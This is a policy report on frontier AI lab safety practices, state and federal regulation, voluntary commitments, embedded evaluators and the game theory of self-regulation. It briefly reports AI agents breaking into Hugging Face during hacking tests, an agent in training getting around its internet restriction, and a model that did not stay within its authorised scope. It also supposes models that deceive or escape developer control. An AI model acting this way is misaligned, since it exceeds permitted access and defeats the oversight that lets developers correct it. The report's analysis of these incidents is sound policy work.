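# Safety practices at AI companies: what developers should be required to do, and how the requirements could be enforced

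## What are lab-level safety practices, and why would a government regulate them?

Lab-level safety practices are the steps an AI company takes to keep its most powerful models from causing severe harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are usually called "labs". The practices include testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, reporting accidents and letting outsiders check the work. The companies started many of these practices themselves. California, New York and Illinois have since made some of them compulsory (*Regulating the Frontier*, from the think tank AEI, 2026). Congress had passed no federal AI law as of October 2026 (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, The Straits Times).

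### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but a statute needs a more precise definition. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations in training, counting both the first run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had revenue above 500 million dollars, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act uses the category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This category overlaps with frontier models, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cautions that the two are not the same.

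The 10^26 threshold is a rough proxy for capability. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described three advantages of such thresholds: computation closely tracks capability among models of one type, regulators can measure it fairly easily, and the cost of training keeps small firms below the threshold. But the threshold can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold. To allow for such cases, California requires its Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

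Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters and monitoring. Internal deployment means using a model within the company that developed it, for instance to write code or run experiments, often before the public has access and sometimes with no plan to release it.

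SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

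A safety framework is the company's published document on how it handles such risks: what it tests for, which results call for action, and what the action is. For example, a developer might give a new model 100 laboratory problems that someone would have to solve to grow a dangerous virus. Its framework might set the threshold at 40 correct answers, roughly what a trained virologist would manage. If the model gets 46, the developer may not release it until engineers have added safeguards that block such help and an outside team has tried and failed to get around them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them. But the developer chooses the problems, the threshold and how hard the outside team should try. Much of the dispute over regulation is about who should make those choices.

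### The main practices

Six practices recur in the state laws and the federal bills.

- Testing establishes whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon; a test of this kind is a dangerous-capability evaluation.
- Security protects the weights from theft and includes containment, the technical barriers that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems.
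- Incident reporting obliges the developer to tell a public authority, by a deadline, when something has gone seriously wrong.
- Outside checks bring in an independent body to test the model or to audit whether the company kept to its own framework.
- Whistleblower channels let employees warn managers or the authorities of a danger without reprisal; SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous one, as the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains.
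- Shutdown ability means that the developer can suspend a model or switch it off, which the AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would make compulsory.

### Why the developer, and not only the user?

A government could leave all of this to the companies and regulate what people do with AI: the bank that scores loan applications with it, the fraudster who forges voices. Proposals to reach further back, to the developer, go back at least to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for it. (Ball has since worked at the White House and at OpenAI; Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.)

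Ball and Ramakrishnan's case rests largely on how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a model is dangerous. A model acquires a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, during training, and a customer who rents the finished product has little chance of noticing it. The public therefore depends on developers to find out what their models can do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dependence to last even under robust regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say this creates an evidence dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. Requiring developers to test their models and disclose the results is attractive partly because it produces evidence before policymakers make larger decisions.

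Harm can also begin before a model has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one developer that sets an unreleased model to trade on the financial markets, and another whose model has aims that differ from the developer's and helps to build its successors. A real case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, another technology company, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. WLRN links several of the bills now before Congress to that incident. The break-in was presumably unlawful already, but a rule on how banks or hospitals use AI would not have applied to anyone involved.

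Theft is another reason to regulate practices inside the lab. A developer can withdraw a model only while the weights stay on its own computers. Once someone steals a copy, they can run it and copy it again without the developer. Security rules therefore have to take effect before a theft, and the company that holds the weights is best placed to follow them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want these duties to apply to whole companies rather than individual models, for example to any firm that spends more than a billion dollars a year on advanced AI research. Some of the risks have little to do with any particular model, such as a badly vetted employee sabotaging a safety system or a firm quietly abolishing the internal body meant to restrain it. They also argue that a law that applied only once a model had shown dangerous traits would give developers a reason not to look for them.

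The opposing view is that rules should target harmful uses of AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes this approach as a default, with existing law applied to AI applications sector by sector. The view has considerable merit, because much of the danger depends on who is using a model and for what. The same model can draft sermons and phishing emails, and fraud is a crime whatever tool is used. Rules on development, by contrast, have to define activities that engineers describe loosely. Lorica asks whether a congressional ban on AI systems improving themselves would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Advocates of use-based rules also want developers to be free to experiment without licences and extensive technical standards.

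Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the sceptics partly on cost, which is the sceptics' own objection. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered a use-based bill, House Bill 1709. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to produce risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect decisions on matters such as hiring or lending. On their reading, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a law aimed at those companies would affect far fewer people.

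Another reply is that some harms are too large to compensate. Insurance, damages and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The law would have to act before the harm occurred. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and the two camps disagree about that. Lorica says he puts the odds on the low side. Anyone who shares his estimate can conclude that sector law deals with most of what will go wrong, while anyone who puts the chance at even a few per cent will conclude that it leaves out the cases that matter most.

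Developer-based rules also have a gap. If dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller firms behind the frontier, a law that binds a handful of large companies will miss them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no good answer to this. They do not oppose all rules on use, and a legislature can have both kinds. The boundary between the two now matters in practice because a draft federal bill of June 2026 would let states keep regulating the use of AI but bar them for three years from regulating how developers build it. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), critics in effect told the drafters that the bill would take away the state rules that matter most for safety.

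### What experts favoured in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out which safety practices for AI developers had support. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, the researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Fifty-one responded.

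On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. Five of the most popular each had support from 98%, or all but one respondent: risk assessment before release, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party model audits, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The scores below show how support varied.

| Practice | Mean agreement |
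|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.9 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 |
| Reporting of safety incidents | 1.7 |
| Pausing development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Emergency plan, including when to switch systems off | 1.6 |
| Treating internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Notifying a government body before release | 0.9 |
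| Notifying other labs before release | 0.4 |

Company respondents were the most favourable overall, with a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. They were less favourable than academics to notifying a government (0.5 against 1.5), but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The modest score for internal deployment looks dated now that SB 53 includes a separate duty covering it.

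These findings are opinions from a particular group of experts. The researchers chose whom to survey and concede that they probably favoured people they knew. About half the respondents worked at the companies in question. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that the abstract wording of the statements increased agreement. It is easier to favour third-party audits when nobody has specified who pays the auditor or what the auditor may see. The survey also did not measure whether companies that follow these practices have fewer accidents.

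### From private practice to licence

Schuett and colleagues also offer a simple model of how a practice becomes law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators write the standards into law, though the steps often overlap. California took a shorter route. Its legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and it made the frameworks mandatory. The steps can be set out as a ladder, according to who writes the rule and who can enforce it:

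1. Private practice: the company does something because it wants to, and can stop without telling anyone.
2. Public promise: the company announces the practice, as leading developers did in the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024, and mainly risks its reputation if it fails to deliver.
3. Legal duty to publish and follow its own rules: the company still writes the framework, but the state can penalise it for breaking it.
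4. Standard set by the state: a public authority decides what is good enough.
5. Licence: the company may not train or release a model until an authority gives permission.

SB 53 belongs mainly on the third rung. According to a committee analysis written for the California Assembly before the bill passed, it prescribes no particular standards for developers' plans. In the invented virus test example, a developer that released the model at a score of 46 without the safeguards would break the law. A developer whose framework had set the threshold at 90 probably would not. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk.

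A Senate draft of September 2026 would reach the fourth rung. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would combine a duty of care, which lets someone other than the company judge whether its precautions were reasonable, with a federal power to block unsafe models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that comes close to requiring a licence, since developers would have to submit their models for government testing before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a full licensing system, in which a new federal department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Ball and Ramakrishnan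 mention nuclear power as the model for oversight this strict, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearance for staff.

Stricter enforcement does not always make AI safer. A careful company may voluntarily do more than a poorly staffed licensing office would require, and a licence based on a bad test does little to protect the public. Different practices may also need different levels of enforcement. Incident reporting needs a public authority to receive the reports, while a company can run its own red team without one. So each practice raises three questions: what exactly to require, how to enforce it, and whether a company's promise would be enough.

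## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Judging by the public evidence, the average company kept about half of the promises it made to the White House in 2023. Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped sell their products, such as the promise to describe what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened a much more demanding promise to stop work on more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, so companies sometimes hold back even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

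### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined the 15 earlier signatories in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to:

- search their models for flaws, with outside help;
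- share information about dangers with governments and with each other;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- label sound and images that AI has generated;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks of AI to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments covered fewer models than this list implies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without having to report on it. The White House also set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

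The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several countries accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, that stated the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

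A few companies already had such a framework. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. GovAI adds that such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*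 (2026) quotes at length:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

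Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for outside checking, which the 2023 commitments did only in part. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no testing method. The signatories are to work out the standards among themselves, so two companies could both claim to have "robust internal controls" and mean quite different things. Even a company that did everything in the accord could not guarantee a safe model, because the science of evaluation is far from good enough, according to developers and evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

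### Scoring the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only the staff who need its model weights access them. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

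The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Scores also varied a great deal from promise to promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any firm with something to sell would want to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Security of model weights had the lowest score, an average of 17%, with 11 companies on zero and none with full marks. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the scores of the individual companies fit the lower figure.)

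A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company met a criterion. A company that keeps its model weights on isolated computers behind armed guards, but publishes nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, would score zero, as would one that keeps them on an ordinary shared drive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but add that for each security criterion, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more. The security promise was also a poor fit for some signatories, because they mostly do not develop their own models.

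The method can also overstate companies' compliance. Labelling of AI-generated content scored 92.2%, but half of the 16 companies made no models that generate sound or images and so had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

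Scores like these cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, had raised this question a year after the first signing, in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). The companies reported more red teaming and more watermarks, but Bommasani could not tell whether they would have done the same without the White House's involvement. Comparing them with similar firms that never signed might have helped, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories.

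### A broader set of grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices, including many they never promised to adopt. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the grades next to the scores from Wang and colleagues.

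| Company | White House promises documented by end of 2024 | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | D- | D- |
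| xAI | did not sign | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | D | F | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | not graded | F | F |

The index is better evidence on matters of fact, such as its finding that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has not published a safety framework. That finding is damaging because Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, had accepted the Seoul commitments, and its framework was due in February 2025. Mistral, a French developer, also accepted the commitments, and in July 2026 the institute was still telling it to publish a full framework.

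The overall grades involve more judgement. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. Some of the 37 indicators also reward agreement with the institute's aims. One measures whether a company's leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could keep all its safety commitments and still score poorly on that indicator. A fall from D to F may mean that a company became less careful, but it may also reflect stricter grading or the two indicators that the institute added this time, on safety incidents and military use.

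According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so keeping to its framework would not require it to do much.

### How the promises changed

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. In the virus example, the developer could raise its threshold from 40 correct answers to 60 before the test, then release the model that scored 46. Anyone who checked the release against the current framework would find no violation.

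Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known case of a promise that changed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures cannot keep up. Anthropic kept the pause when it revised the policy in October 2024 and twice in spring 2025, but dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a further revision on 2 April.

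One Anthropic executive justified the change by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as an improvement that drew on more than two years of experience and would make its decisions more transparent. The new policy does add regular risk reports, with provision for outside review, and a public roadmap of safety work.

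There is a reasonable argument for letting companies revise their safety frameworks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the early frameworks to the first version of a software product, released to find out what is wrong with it. Nobody yet knew how to measure the risks well, and a company that feared being held to every word would write down very little. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

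This argument works well for the technical parts of a framework. If engineers discover that a biology test is too easy, they should replace it. It works less well for a promise to pause, which was meant to bind the company when stopping would be expensive. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when rivals move quickly offers little protection in the situation that worried people. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and some now regard any such commitment as worthless. That last view seems too strong. Anthropic announced and explained the change, and outsiders had no right to block changes to a policy that the company itself called voluntary. But because companies can revise their frameworks in this way, a framework's date matters as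 much as its contents.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. OpenAI also said it would keep its protections above the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom. These conditions have some value, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Even if it keeps its protections stronger than a rival's, they could still end up much weaker than they were originally.

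The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in the first half of 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But none of them offered to pause first, and all made their support conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others can verify.

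Companies have also published reports on their models late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without an equivalent report, saying it was not a frontier model. The narrow wording of the 2023 commitments arguably allowed OpenAI's omission. Google's explanation is harder to accept, because the public was already using the model.

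### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic showed more restraint in the second half of 2026 than one would expect from their weakened promises. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its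 models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

These decisions count in the companies' favour. Holding back a flagship model gives rivals time to catch up, and a company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to release it with a warning. Companies can also pause without a pledge to do so, as Anthropic did with some of its work six months after dropping its pledge.

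However, most of these pauses came after something had already gone wrong, whereas the original pledges were meant to stop a company before that point. OpenAI also kept the right to decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has yet to test these allegations.

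### Have the companies let evaluators in?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on 12 September to do the same. These promises are easier to check than most because a company either embeds the evaluators or doesn't.

Anthropic has largely done what it said it would. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal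 systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's prior approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

The arrangement with Accenture is weaker evidence of independence. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. If Anthropic had made an arrangement only with Accenture, one could reasonably have doubted whether it had kept the spirit of its promise.

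OpenAI took until 16 November to announce agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It gave them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data. Apollo is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks.

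OpenAI gives outside assessors much less access than its employees get. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it selects the staff Apollo's assessors may speak with. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

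Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks well of the four organisations, but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. This matters because the accord requires only an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and OpenAI can plausibly claim to have found four. Altman promised employee-like access, which OpenAI has yet to provide, judging by the published terms.

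A dispute over staff may matter more than the written terms. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who think they could be fired for a conversation will probably say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

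## When does self-regulation work, and does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Under self-regulation, the companies in an industry agree on safety rules and hold one another to them. AI companies have so far done more to agree on rules than to enforce them on one another. American nuclear operators have done both since 1979, backed by a federal regulator that can revoke a plant's licence, and by most accounts this has made their plants much safer. American chemical companies tried self-regulation without penalties, and those that took part cut their pollution no faster than those that did not. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but it has no comparable inspectors, and no American authority licenses developers.

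### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model. Each can test its model carefully or cut corners to reach the market sooner. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

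If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 for cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 for care and 2 for cutting corners. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had been careful. Trust does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because A would gain 1 by cutting corners even if it were certain that B would be careful.

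A penalty can solve this problem. Cutting corners is always worth 1 more than care, so care becomes the better choice when the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is above 1. If the fine is 3 and a regulator catches half of all offenders, the expected penalty is 1.5. Cutting corners is then worth 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one, while care is still worth 3 and 1. But if the regulator catches only a quarter of offenders, the expected penalty falls to 0.75 and both companies keep cutting corners.

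With two of the numbers swapped, each company gets 4 if both take care, and a company that cuts corners alone gets only 3. This might happen if customers have learned to avoid the less safe product.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, but still prefers to cut corners if B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 1 + 3p to A on average and cutting corners is worth 2 + p, so A prefers to be careful whenever p is above one half.

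Trust may therefore be enough to make both companies careful in this game, without any fines. B can earn A's trust by letting outsiders check its work and publish what they find. But mistrust can also sustain itself, because if each company expects the other to cut corners, both will. A small penalty makes that less likely. With an expected penalty of 0.5, A needs to see only a 25% chance that B will be careful before it is careful too.

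### Which game describes AI?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed the general form of this game. They list five things that make care more likely: more trust in the rival, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cutting corners alone, and a larger loss when everyone cuts corners. In the tables, the first is the probability p and the other four are the payoffs.

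They leave open which game AI companies are in, and whether there is a serious problem. Companies race to cut corners only if being first brings a real advantage, and they cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better because latecomers can build on the leader's work and know more about the market. Where being first matters, a close rival makes the problem worse. They also ask why drug companies, which profit from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their best explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

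The incentives also change when companies play the game repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A gains 1 this year by cutting corners. If B notices and stops being careful, A then loses 1 in every later year, because it gets 2 where it used to get 3. A company that expects to compete for decades therefore has reason to stay careful. This depends on B being able to see what A did, and on enough years remaining for A's losses to outweigh its gain. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

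The companies' behaviour in 2026 doesn't settle which game they are in. Anthropic and OpenAI said they could accept a pause if their rivals stopped too, under terms that others could verify. A company in a stag hunt would say this sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a deal that restrained its rivals, and would then have a reason to break it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the stag hunt, since it held back without waiting for others. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, which it explained partly by what competitors were doing, is evidence for the prisoner's dilemma.

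Whether self-regulation works probably depends on the safety practice. A chatbot that gives wrong answers loses customers, so its developer has its own reasons to fix it. But the theft of a model's weights might harm millions of people who never bought anything from the developer, and customers cannot see how well the developer guards the weights. Trout (2025) makes a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* between routine product faults, which markets discourage fairly well, and rare catastrophes, which they do not. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) Voluntary rules are therefore likely to be weakest for the risks that worry people most.

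### The chemical industry tries it without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

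The codes contained more than 100 management practices but, like AI companies' safety frameworks, let each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could start by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel persistent offenders but had expelled nobody by the time researchers studied the programme.

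*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using factories' reports of toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then calculated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, so they could compare a paint factory with other paint factories of its size.

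The companies that joined were dirtier for their size and sector than those that stayed out, and from 1990 they also improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation of annual improvement, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, and more confident that it did not make them better.

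The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but most of the faster improvement after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox estimate that the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. A simple before-and-after comparison of the whole industry would have missed this difference and made the programme look like a success.

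King and Lenox give two reasons why a self-regulation programme can fail. A company with a poor record can join to look respectable, and a member can do less than it promised because nobody checks. Both problems arise when outsiders cannot tell members apart. Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

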